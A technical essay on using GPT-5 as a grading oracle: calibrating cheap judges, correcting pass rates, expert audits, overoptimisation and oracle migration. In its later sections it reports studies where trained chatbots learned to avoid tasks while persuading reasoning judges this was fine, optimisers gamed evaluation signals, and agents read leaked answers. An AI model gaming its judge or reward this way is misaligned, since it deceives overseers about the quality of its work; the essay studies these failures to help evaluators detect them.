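4. **Test for family preference on known answers.** Compare how often the oracle passes wrong answers from its relatives and from unrelated models. If it passes 30% of the first and 10% of the second, and each system is wrong 15% of the time, the relative gains 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points. The oracle shouldn't compare the two if 3 points would change the decision.

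5. **Try questions that divide careful people.** Match the replies for quality and allow ties. An oracle that nearly always chooses one side should not pick winners on such questions.

6. **Look for shared errors.** Collect questions on which a common belief is wrong or has recently become outdated, and have an expert confirm the answers. If GPT-5 approves 40 of 50 replies that give a repealed notice period, it should not grade housing law without the current code, even if it passed every other check. Adding more models to the panel is no remedy if they approve the same 40.

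## Using the oracle to calibrate a cheap judge

GPT-5 can label every answer in a small evaluation. In a large one, an evaluator may prefer to score every answer with a cheap judge and use a few GPT-5 labels to correct the scores. Landesberg and Narayan's method, Causal Judge Evaluation, does this to estimate the average label GPT-5 would give each system's answers.

### From cheap scores to an estimate

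The evaluator collects every system's answers to the same prompts, and the cheap judge scores them all. GPT-5 then labels a random sample, perhaps 5%, of the answers from one system, called the base system.

The next step is to fit a map, f, that predicts GPT-5's label from the cheap judge's score. The fit uses isotonic regression, which never lets the prediction fall as the score rises. Suppose answers with scores of 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 have average GPT-5 labels of 0.50, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.86. The middle two labels are out of order, so the method pools them and, if the groups are equally large, predicts 0.70 for both. Pooling doesn't change the overall average, so the predictions for the slice have the same average as GPT-5's labels.

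Landesberg and Narayan recommend calibrating on the answer's length as well as its score, because cheap judges often give higher scores to long answers whatever their quality. They combine score and length into one index with a smooth curve, rank the answers by that index and fit the isotonic map to the ranks. Answers with the same score but different lengths can then get different predictions, which is useful when the judge gives most answers the same score. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) found that 61.0% of 480 labelled answers from the study's public sample had a cheap score of exactly 0.85.

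A fixed penalty for length would be riskier than a map fitted to GPT-5's labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that removing the effect of length made a judge worse at finding the best answers on two datasets where the reference ratings rose with length. The fitted map avoids this mistake, but it reproduces any unjustified bias toward length in GPT-5's labels.

The evaluator now applies the map to all n answers from a system and adds the average residual, the amount by which GPT-5's labels differ from their predictions:

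V̂ = (1/n) Σ f(Sᵢ, Xᵢ) + (1/m) Σ [Yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(Sᵢ, Xᵢ)]

Here X is the answer's length. The first sum covers every answer, and the second covers the m answers that GPT-5 labelled. The map f₋ᵢ is fitted without answer i, so no answer helps to predict its own label. If the calibrated scores average 0.770 and GPT-5's labels average 0.015 below the predicted values, the estimate is 0.755.

A different slice would have produced a different map, and the confidence interval has to allow for this. The evaluator uses the bootstrap, which resamples the prompts at random with repeats allowed, refits the map and recalculates the estimate. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. Each draw keeps all the answers to a prompt together because a hard prompt tends to lower every system's score.

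A map that suits the base system may not suit another one, so each new system needs an audit. GPT-5 labels 50 to 200 of the new system's answers, and the evaluator tests whether

E[Y − f(S, X)] = 0

where the average is over that system's answers. If the condition fails, the evaluator can refit the map with the new labels or decline to report an absolute score. The condition concerns only the average, so a map that overrates some answers and underrates others can pass. Checking the residuals separately in each tenth of the score range catches some of these errors.

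Small audits can also miss a bias that matters. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, 50 labels give their average to within about 0.055 at 95% confidence, and 200 labels to within 0.028. Two good chatbots may differ by less than either margin. At 0.22 cents a label, 2,000 labels would cost $4.40 and narrow the margin to 0.009, so there is little reason to stop at 200.

### The test on 4,961 prompts

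Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. They used five systems: Llama 3.3 70B as the base, a clone of it with a different random seed, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, the base model with an unusual system prompt, and a version instructed to confuse and mislead users. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano, whose price was about a sixteenth of GPT-5's. GPT-5 labelled every answer, so the researchers could compare each estimate with GPT-5's own average.

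| Method | Pairs of systems in the right order | Typical error | 95% intervals that contain GPT-5's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cheap scores | 90.9% | 0.083 | 0% |
| Calibrated on score | 91.8% | 0.022 | About 95% |
| Calibrated on score and length | 94.4% | 0.026 | About 95% |

The figures average over runs with 500 to 5,000 prompts, 5% to 100% of them labelled by GPT-5. The last two columns exclude the unhelpful system. With all the prompts and 5% of them labelled, the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly. That run cost $4.05, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 grade everything. The $4.05 covers $3.50 of cheap scores and about 250 GPT-5 labels, but no audits. Landesberg and Narayan say audits add 10% to 20% to the cost at first, but auditing four systems with 200 labels each would add $1.76, or 43%.

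The raw intervals never contained the right value because they were narrow and centred in the wrong place. In Sood's sample, the cheap scores averaged 0.840 and GPT-5's labels 0.754. An interval from 5,000 cheap scores would extend only about 0.004 either side of its centre, far too little to cover that gap of 0.086. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found 0% coverage for uncorrected scores from a biased judge. When Landesberg and Narayan tested intervals that corrected the scores but treated the map as exact, only 15% to 52% contained the right value.

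Calibration improved the ranking much less than it improved the levels. Five systems form ten pairs, and four include the unhelpful system, which is easy to spot. If a method always gets those four right, an overall accuracy of 90.9% corresponds to about 85% on the other six, and 94.4% to about 91%. One of the six compares the base system with its clone. These differ only by chance, so matching GPT-5's ordering of them is weak evidence that a method can detect quality.

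The 5% slice was an economical choice, and it was smaller than the most precise one for the money. If a cheap score costs c_S and a label c_Y, the best number of labels per scored prompt is

m/n = √(c_S/c_Y) × √(σ²_cal/σ²_eval)

The second ratio compares the uncertainty from fitting the map with the uncertainty from sampling prompts. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, fitting the map contributed about 90% of the variance, so the ratio is 0.90 × 50 / (0.10 × 1,000), or 0.45. A cheap score cost 0.064 times as much as a label, so the best share of prompts to label is √0.064 × √0.45, or about 17%. When five systems use the same map, this share is multiplied by √5, which raises it to 38%.

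The word "causal" in the method's name comes from the more ambitious aim of estimating a new system's quality from the base system's old answers. The researchers gave each old answer more weight if the new system was more likely to have written it. This ordered 38% of pairs correctly, and 47% after they stabilised the weights, while guessing would get 50%. Two systems seldom write the same long answer, so the old answers contained very little of what the new systems would say. The researchers recommend using fresh answers, which are cheap to generate.

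### Failed audits

Three of the four new systems passed their audits. The unhelpful one failed, with an average residual of −0.31, which means the map overrated it by almost a third of the scale. The map was fitted to ordinary answers, few of which were terrible, and isotonic regression predicts the same label for everything below the lowest score in the slice.

Landesberg and Narayan say the unhelpful system's rank was still right, because its "corrected value" of about 0.48 was well below the others' values of about 0.75. But 0.48 appears to be the value before correction. If it were the corrected value, the uncorrected one would be 0.79, which would have ranked the unhelpful system first. Subtracting 0.31 from 0.48 gives 0.17, which fits Sood's figures better. On 20 shared prompts, GPT-5 scored this system 0.645 lower than the base system.

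Two more audits failed in a test on 257 programming problems, where unit tests replaced GPT-5 as the oracle. GPT-4o was the base system and GPT-4o mini was the cheap judge. The average residual was −0.280 for a system that wrote deliberately buggy code, and −0.065 when GPT-4o mini judged its own code. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the −0.065 to the judge grading its own work, and advise against letting any model grade itself without an audit.

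That is good advice, but the pass rates point to a simpler explanation for this result. GPT-4o's code passed the tests 87.4% of the time and GPT-4o mini's 80.9%, a gap of exactly 6.5 points. The calibrated judge therefore gave both systems the same average. It also gave the buggy code about 84%, although only 56.0% of it passed. The two systems that passed their audits had pass rates within 0.2 points of GPT-4o's. A judge that can barely tell working code from broken code would produce this pattern whoever wrote the code, because its best prediction for every answer would be close to the base system's average.

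So a system can pass an audit just by being about as good as the base system. The evaluator should also check how much the calibrated scores vary. If the calibration map is nearly flat, the cheap judge adds almost no information, and a system that is better or worse than the base system will fail the audit.

### Correcting pass rates instead

When verdicts are only pass or fail, an evaluator can correct for the judge's error rates directly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let q₁ be the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of incorrect answers that it fails. If the judge passes a share p of all answers, the corrected pass rate is

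θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct replies to tenants and fails 70% of incorrect ones, and a chatbot is right 60% of the time. The judge passes 66% of the chatbot's replies (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4), and the formula recovers the true rate: (0.66 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.60. Without the correction, the pass rate would overstate the accuracy of any chatbot that is right less than 75% of the time and understate it for any that is right more often.

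The evaluator estimates q₁ and q₀ from answers that people have labelled. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the corrected rate in this example has a margin of error of about ±8 points, however many answers the judge grades. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

The denominator, called Youden's J, is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Dividing by it magnifies every error in the other estimates, by a factor of 2.4 when J is 0.41 and 20 when J is 0.05. Landesberg and Narayan compared the two corrections on 9,999 preference pairs, using a judge with a J of about 0.41. Both produced intervals with roughly the right coverage, but the typical error was 0.004 for calibration and 0.061 for misclassification correction. Calibration also uses the judge's full score, while misclassification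 correction uses only whether the score is above a threshold.

The one real advantage of misclassification correction is that it only requires the judge's error rates on right and wrong answers to stay the same, not the share of right answers. Landesberg and Narayan tested this by changing the share of wins in the calibration data from about 51% to 30%. Their own method's estimates became 0.14 too low, while the errors from misclassification correction stayed below 0.007. The code experiment had the same weakness as their method, because the map reflected GPT-4o's pass rate and was applied to weaker systems. But misclassification correction would not have fixed this, because the judge's J on code was about 0.05.

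The judge's error rates may also differ between systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that one shared correction can then bias a comparison, and that the bias is larger when J is small. Suppose two chatbots are both right 70% of the time, and the judge passes 90% of the right replies from each. It fails 70% of the second chatbot's wrong replies but only 50% of the first's, because the first's sound more authoritative. The raw pass rates are 78% and 72%. If the evaluator corrects both with the second chatbot's error rates, they become 80% and 70%, so the correction widens a false gap from 6 points to 10. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an extension that lets error rates vary between kinds of answer, although someone still has to label answers of each kind.

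Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether a system meets a standard, such as being right 90% of the time. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's error rates on a small labelled sample and builds them into a test that limits the chance of approving a system that falls short.

### Accuracy means agreement with GPT-5

In the main experiment, "accuracy" means agreement with GPT-5. I found no comparison of GPT-5's labels with human ratings in Landesberg and Narayan's main text or appendices. According to a figure caption, the oracle in real use would typically be human raters or business outcomes. The code test and the comparison on preference pairs used other references, so they don't measure the quality of GPT-5's labels either.

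GPT-5 also ran at a temperature of 1, because OpenAI did not offer temperature 0 for it at the time, and it scored each answer only once. The study therefore can't show how much GPT-5's scores would vary if it scored the same answers again. That variation would hardly affect the averages. If repeated scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in an average over 4,961 answers would be about 0.0014.

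Bias is the greater worry. The audit compares the calibrated scores only with GPT-5's labels, so it can't detect errors in those labels. Suppose, in the tenant's reply example, that the map turns the cheap judge's score of 0.90 into 0.75, which is also GPT-5's label. The residual is then zero, although the housing lawyers would settle on 0.40. A chatbot could give outdated law in every answer and still pass the audit if GPT-5 consistently missed the error, as it did here.

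### When the ranking reverses

Neither an average level nor a ranking needs the full bridge assumption. A level is right if GPT-5's bias, b, averages zero over the system's answers, and a ranking is right if the leader's extra bias is smaller than its lead:

E₁[b] − E₂[b] < E₁[Y] − E₂[Y]

The two biases don't even have to be equal. A lead of 0.10 survives if GPT-5 overrates the leader by 0.09 more than its rival, but a lead of 0.02 doesn't survive a difference of 0.04:

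| | GPT-5's average | Overrating that experts find | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Second chatbot | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

The evaluator would choose the wrong chatbot here even if every GPT-5-based check succeeded, with the calibrated scores matching GPT-5's averages to three decimal places and both systems passing their audits.

Finding such a reversal takes many expert labels. If the difference between an expert's verdict and GPT-5's has a standard deviation of 0.2, and experts label n answers from each chatbot, the standard error of the difference in overrating is

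√(0.2²/n + 0.2²/n) = 0.2 × √(2/n)

Setting this to 0.01 gives n = 800 labels per chatbot, or 1,600 in total, which would cost $32,000 at $20 a label. The 95% interval for the corrected gap would then run from about −0.04 to 0, so the experts would only just detect the reversal. An 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 1,600 labels per chatbot.

Having experts grade both chatbots' answers to the same prompts is cheaper than having them grade a separate set of answers from each. If GPT-5's errors on the two answers have a correlation of 0.5, 400 shared prompts give the same standard error as 800 separate answers from each chatbot. An evaluator who can't afford that many can still use a smaller sample to rule out a large bias, and should then report that the two chatbots are too close to separate.

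Sood proposes estimating how often one system beats another instead of their average scores, because the cheap judge may be better at comparing answers than at scoring them. The correlation between its scores and GPT-5's was only 0.39. On 49 prompts with two labelled answers, the judge gave tied scores 23 times and agreed with GPT-5 on 22 of the other 26. But 18 of those 22 pairs included the unhelpful system. On the other eight untied pairs, the judge agreed with GPT-5 four times, no better than guessing. A win rate is still easier to interpret than a small gap in scores, though it doesn't show whether the wins were narrow or large.

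An oracle can rank systems wrongly even if it makes the same kinds of error on all of them. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines when judges' scores can reveal the correct ranking without true labels. If the scores have two levels, such as pass and fail, and the judge's error rates are the same for every system, the ranking comes out right under mild conditions. With three or more levels, the correct ranking can be impossible to recover, even from unlimited data.

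Suppose a chatbot's reply to a tenant should score 0 if it is wrong, 0.5 if partly right and 1 if right, but GPT-5 gives every partly right reply a 1. One chatbot is always partly right, so its true average is 0.50. Another is right 55% of the time and wrong otherwise, so its true average is 0.55. GPT-5 applies the same rule to both but gives the first an average of 1.00 and the second 0.55, which reverses their order.

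### Experts, GPT-5 and a cheap judge together

An evaluator who wants results in terms of expert judgement can add a third level to the design. The cheap judge scores every answer, GPT-5 labels a random sample of them, and experts label a random sample of those. With H for an expert's verdict, the estimate for each system is

V̂ = average of f(S) + average of (Y − f(S)) + average of (H − Y)

The first average covers all the answers, the second covers GPT-5's sample and the third covers the experts' sample. The next table shows what each level might contribute for one chatbot with 5,000 answers. The standard deviations are assumptions, and the prices come from earlier examples.

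| Level | Answers | Cost | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated cheap scores | 5,000 | $0.70 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| GPT-5 minus calibrated score | 500 | $1.10 | 0.20 | 0.009 |
| Expert minus GPT-5 | 100 | $2,000 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

The combined standard error is about 0.022, and the experts account for nearly all of the cost and uncertainty. The cheap judge isn't worth the trouble here, because GPT-5 could label all 5,000 answers for $11, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.020. If the two differences vary equally, the square-root rule for the top two levels gives √(20/0.0022), or about 95 GPT-5 labels for every expert label. The cheap judge becomes useful at much larger volumes. For a million answers, GPT-5 would cost $2,200 and the cheap judge $140.

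For each system, the evaluator needs to check the calibrated judge against GPT-5 and GPT-5 against the experts. The first check is that Y − f(S), the GPT-5 score minus the calibrated judge score, averages zero. The second compares the average of H − Y, the expert score minus the GPT-5 score, between systems. If that average is the same for all of them, GPT-5's ranking holds even if its scores are too high or too low. If it differs, each system needs its own correction, and pooling the expert labels across systems to save money would hide the differences.

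A team can also build all three levels and still lose the benefit of the top one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. The reported agreement between judge and reference therefore mostly measures agreement with another model, which the paper acknowledges as a real weakness. All of the models also came from one family, so they may share errors. Reporting agreement with the 15 human scores separately would have been safer, even though such a small sample gives a wide margin of error.

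### How many true labels a judge can save

A judge saves more true labels when its verdicts follow those labels more closely. If the correlation between them is r and the judge grades an unlimited number of answers, the best correction reduces the number of true labels needed by a fraction r². A correlation of 0.9 therefore saves 81% of the labels, and 0.5 saves 25%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no correction method can save more than half of the labels. A simple case shows where the half comes from. Suppose a system answers a share θ of questions correctly, with θ above one half, and the judge's verdicts are right equally often. The judge then makes mistakes on a share 1 − θ of the answers. Its verdicts are most informative if all of those mistakes are rejections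 of correct answers, so that everything it approves is truly correct. Working out the correlation for that case gives

r² = 1 − 1/(2θ)

For a system that is right a fraction θ of the time, the evaluator still needs 1/(2θ) of the labels. That fraction is 62.5% when the system is right 80% of the time and 55.6% when it is right 90% of the time, and it never falls below 50%. Any other pattern of mistakes makes the saving smaller. Dorner and colleagues also found that the savings in practice were smaller than this limit.

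The limit matters most when GPT-5 grades its successors. If GPT-5 is no more accurate at judging a newer model's answers than that model is at producing them, a study that would need 1,000 expert labels without GPT-5 still needs at least 500 with it. An oracle can reduce the number of expert labels far more when it grades much weaker chatbots. In the reversal example, experts alone would need 1,250 labels per chatbot if their verdicts had a standard deviation of 0.25. GPT-5's labels cut that by 36%, to 800.

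By the same formula, cheap scores with a correlation of 0.39 save only about 15% of the GPT-5 labels needed to estimate one system's average to a given precision, or somewhat more if length adds information. Most of the 99% reduction in labels, from about 25,000 to 250, came from accepting less precision than full labelling gives and from using one system's labels to calibrate the scores of all five. Sharing labels in this way is sound only for systems that pass their audits.

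## Keeping the oracle valid as systems are optimised and models change

An expert audit can show that GPT-5 grades a chatbot's ordinary answers well. If the developers then use GPT-5 to choose between drafts, rewrite prompts or train a new version, the chatbot's answers will change, and GPT-5 will overrate more of them. The earlier audit is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 grades the new answers.

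### Picking the best of many drafts

Suppose a chatbot writes n drafts of its reply to the tenant, and GPT-5 picks the one to send. GPT-5's label is Y = Y* + e. Across drafts, real quality Y* averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the error e averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.06. If both follow a normal distribution and are independent, the drafts that receive a label y have an average real quality of

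E[Y* | Y = y] = 0.50 + s(y − 0.50)

s = 0.08² / (0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.64

However many drafts GPT-5 chooses from, 64% of the apparent gain is real. The draft it rates highest out of 100 has an average label of 0.75 from GPT-5 and an average real quality of 0.66. GPT-5 therefore overrates the winner by 0.09 on average, even though it has no bias on drafts in general.

In this example, the chatbot also invents an official endorsement in one draft out of 200. GPT-5 can't check the endorsement and gives that draft 1.00, while careful judges would give it 0.20.

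| Drafts | Label, ordinary errors only | Real quality, ordinary errors only | Label, with the rare flaw | Real quality, with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

With the flaw, choosing from ten drafts still helps, but choosing from a thousand almost always selects a terrible reply with a perfect score. An audit of unselected drafts would probably miss the problem, because the flaw adds only 0.004 to GPT-5's average error and a random sample of 200 drafts has a 37% chance of containing no example of it.

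### The gold reward model

The best-known measurements of this effect come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model scores answers to predict which of two people would prefer, and developers use the scores to train a chatbot. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements the researchers needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of them. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

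The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised chatbot's answers have moved from the original ones. The gain in gold score R closely followed these formulas:

Best of n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α reflects the initial benefit of optimisation and β how quickly it wears off. For best of n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. The KL divergence in this case is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so if the score peaks at 10 drafts, the gain disappears at about 740. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results for n = 60,000.

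Gao and colleagues give the same formula as the example above for the real share of a gain. They point out that errors of that simple kind can't make quality fall, so the decline they saw must have another cause. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies were less prone to it.

In this experiment the gold model is right by definition. The researchers measured how a proxy diverges from its oracle, and they list the gap between the gold labels and what people want as their main omission. An evaluator who optimises directly against GPT-5 faces only the gap between GPT-5's judgements and what people want, and these curves don't measure that gap.

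Two later studies extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold reward model and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to study how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). By that rule, 300,000 comparisons support a gain only about a quarter larger than 3,000 do, so collecting more labels from the oracle makes heavy optimisation safer only slowly.

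### Training against judges and rubrics

Developers now often train chatbots by having a judge model check each answer against a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on medical and science questions, then checked the training judge's verdicts against those of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

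When GPT-4o mini was the judge, all three panel members rejected 39% of the medical criteria it newly credited early in training. By the end, all three rejected 65%. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues did not train against GPT-5, but they tested it on the untrained model's medical answers. It agreed with the panel on 92.6% of criteria, almost the same as GPT-OSS-120B (92.1%), and wrongly credited 4.4%. Because the untrained model satisfied only about 30% of the rubric, roughly one in seven of GPT-5's credits was wrong. This figure is more relevant than the 4.4% because training rewards the credits.

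A better judge also can't fix a bad rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the model for including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding. The rubric in the GPT-5 calibration study has a similar gap, because it omits accuracy.

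The panel consists of models that may share a bias against long answers, and the researchers trained only once in each setting. But other studies found similar results. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training for clinical consultations raised coverage by 5 points and lowered appropriateness by 28, and the pattern appeared in every repeated run. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, also found that some aspects of quality fell while the total rubric score rose.

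A trained model can also learn to mislead its judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard and trained chatbots against smaller judges that imitated it. When the judges didn't reason, the chatbots' gold scores eventually fell, which is the familiar pattern. Chatbots trained against reasoning judges kept earning high gold scores, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the chatbots had learned to avoid the task and persuade the judge that this was appropriate.

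The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. It gave a small Llama model a win rate of about 90% over Gemini 2.0 Flash in creative writing. The gold judge's instructions already included a rule against manipulative answers, so a warning in the prompt is not enough. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge had also differed much less in how often they agreed with the gold standard on ordinary answers. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't show that an oracle is safe to train against.

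### Failures in self-improving agents

Optimisation doesn't require training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes several months of running systems in which one model repeatedly rewrote an AI agent's instructions, or a judge's, and kept the changes that raised the score. Most of the work was legal and commercial document review. The paper counts eleven failures of the evaluation signal, although its list has twelve entries:

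| Source | Failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Leniency | Gave 4 out of 5 to code that exposed passwords and silently discarded errors |
| Judge | Wrong priorities | Failed an agent that flagged an illegal 36-month term but not a stray semicolon |
| Judge | Rigid wording | Rejected a sound explanation that lacked an expected phrase |
| Judge | Score before reasons | Chose a number first and then justified it |
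| Scoring program | Hidden default | Replaced unreadable verdicts with a 3 out of 5 |
| Scoring program | Format crash | Gave correct findings no credit because they arrived as a list |
| Scoring program | Strict matching | Failed correct quotations that left out standard wording |
| Labels | Inversion | Recorded some contract violations as compliant |
| Labels | Impossible case | Required the agent to flag a harmless full stop as a serious violation |
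| Optimisation | Leaked answers | Agents that could read stored answers scored 100%, compared with 68.1% without access |
| Optimisation | Judge's vocabulary | The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects |
| Optimisation | Small sample | A judge tuned on 15 code directories matched 80% of labels there and 51.9% across all 54 |

Optimisation made ordinary mistakes much worse. One inverted label marked an agent wrong for noticing that a contract lacked required tax clauses, so the optimiser deleted the agent's tax rules. In another run, the optimiser replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, and the scoring program filled in a score of 3 each time, which happened to be closer to the human ratings than the original scores had been. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted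 the broken prompt.

The paper recommends fixed checks that a model's approval can't override. One is a canary, a test case that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect total score reveals a leak. Another is a set of test cases that the optimiser never sees. In the largest test, the score rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. The paper treats the similar gains as evidence of real improvement, but the gain on the hidden set amounts to only two cases.

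The evidence for its best fix is similarly thin. Four rounds of rewriting a judge's rubric didn't help, but making the judge give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. The gain is five directories out of 54, or three when measured against the original rubric. Still, the change takes almost no effort and is worth trying.

### When maximising a proxy does harm

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* asks when maximising a simplified measure does harm. It builds on a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which value depends on several features, resources are limited, and the proxy counts only some of the features. They proved that maximising the proxy eventually pushes every uncounted feature to its lowest possible level, because reducing an uncounted feature frees resources for the counted ones.

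This isn't always bad, because the uncounted features may hardly matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition called Compactness for when it is, but Neth objects that it excludes any measure of value that has a floor. It therefore couldn't apply to quality scores that run from 0 to 1. Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** every best possible outcome keeps at least one uncounted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to a best outcome.
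- **Actual Balance:** some uncounted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves us worse off than if we had done nothing.

Neth's numerical example can be applied to a chatbot. Let c be completeness and a be accuracy, with a true value of c + a and a resource limit of 2^c + 2^a ≤ 20. The best reply scores about 3.32 on each, for a value of 6.64. Optimising for a rubric that counts only completeness leads to c = 4.25 and a = 0, for a value of 4.25. A chatbot that started with 3 of each falls from 6 to 4.25, while one that started with 2 of each rises from 4 to 4.25. Minimal Balance holds for both chatbots, but Actual Balance holds only for the first.

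These results describe what happens when a proxy is fully maximised, and Neth accepts that a proxy may be fine if it isn't optimised too hard. Stopping early is one option, but someone has to notice when real quality begins to fall. That is difficult, since the proxy is used because real quality is hard to measure. Expert audits during optimisation are the obvious way to check.

I think the reply succeeds for measurement and mild selection. Scoring two finished chatbots with GPT-5 doesn't change either of them, and choosing the better one applies very little selection. But the evaluator needs to know how the developers built the chatbots, because if one developer has already tried a thousand prompts against GPT-5 or trained on its verdicts, even a single comparison may favour the chatbot that exploits GPT-5's errors.

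### New versions, new questions and better systems

An oracle can also become less valid even when nobody is optimising against it. *Who Drifted* (2026) notes that a provider can change how a judge scores through an unannounced update. Even an unchanged judge can get worse when users start asking different questions or the rules change. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this loss of agreement with people "judge drift". GPT-5 could grade answers about housing well for months and then start making mistakes on the day a new law takes effect.

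Providers also retire models. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5's August 2025 version on December 11, 2026, after six months' notice, and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. A user forum thread, *Clarification needed*, shows that OpenAI earlier recommended GPT-5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol came out on September 29, according to endoflife.date's *openai api models*, so evaluators have just over ten weeks from its release to run it alongside GPT-5. Microsoft's Azure service may allow longer, since a support answer from the spring, *clarification on oai model expiration date*, gives a retirement date of February 5, 2027.

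The systems under test may also improve until most of the oracle's rejections are mistakes. Suppose GPT-5 rejects 80% of wrong answers and 4% of correct ones. If a chatbot is wrong 30% of the time, about 10% of GPT-5's rejections are mistakes. If its successor is wrong only 3% of the time, about 62% of the rejections are mistakes. Developers who use the rejected answers as a list of faults to fix would then mostly be changing correct answers.

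Switching to a newer oracle makes old and new scores hard to compare. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter by having three pairs of successive judge models score the same machine learning proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by the same amount on specially chosen test items, but on ordinary proposals the gap was 0.11 standard deviations, which could be chance.

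The third pair showed why an average isn't enough. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top 30% changed when it replaced version 3.1. It still wrote specific reasons for each score, so someone who read a few verdicts might not have noticed that the scores were nearly all the same. This was partly due to the wording of the prompt, and it didn't happen when the same model reviewed code.

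Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change and recommend a different response to each:

- If all the scores move up or down but the order stays the same, the evaluator can adjust the old scores to the new scale.
- If the order changes, no adjustment to the scores can restore it, and the new judge has to rescore the old answers.
- If the new judge gives almost everything the same score, the evaluator shouldn't use it in that form.

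They estimate that about 200 calls on a fixed set of items can identify the kind of change. They set the exact thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the same thresholds then gave the right diagnosis for two later pairs of models.

### Moving from GPT-5 to GPT-6.1 Sol

An evaluator who grades housing answers could manage the change like this:

1. **Record everything.** Save each prompt, answer and label, with the oracle's dated version, instructions, reasoning effort and reference material. An undated name such as "gpt-5" isn't enough, because a provider may later point it to a different model.

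2. **Build a fixed anchor set.** Have lawyers label 200 answers, including ordinary ones, excellent ones and some with planted flaws. At $20 each, this costs $4,000. Keep the set private and don't use it for calibration or training. *Who Drifted* mixes anchors into the oracle's normal work and scores them again at regular intervals. The answers and the human labels never change, so any lasting shift in the oracle's scores must come from the oracle.

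3. **Set a sensible alarm.** If two scores for the same answer typically differ by 0.1, the average change across 200 anchors has a standard error of 0.007. A weekly test at the usual 5% level would give two or three false alarms a year. An alarm at a shift of 0.02 would give about one every four years. At GPT-5's prices, each weekly check costs 44 cents.

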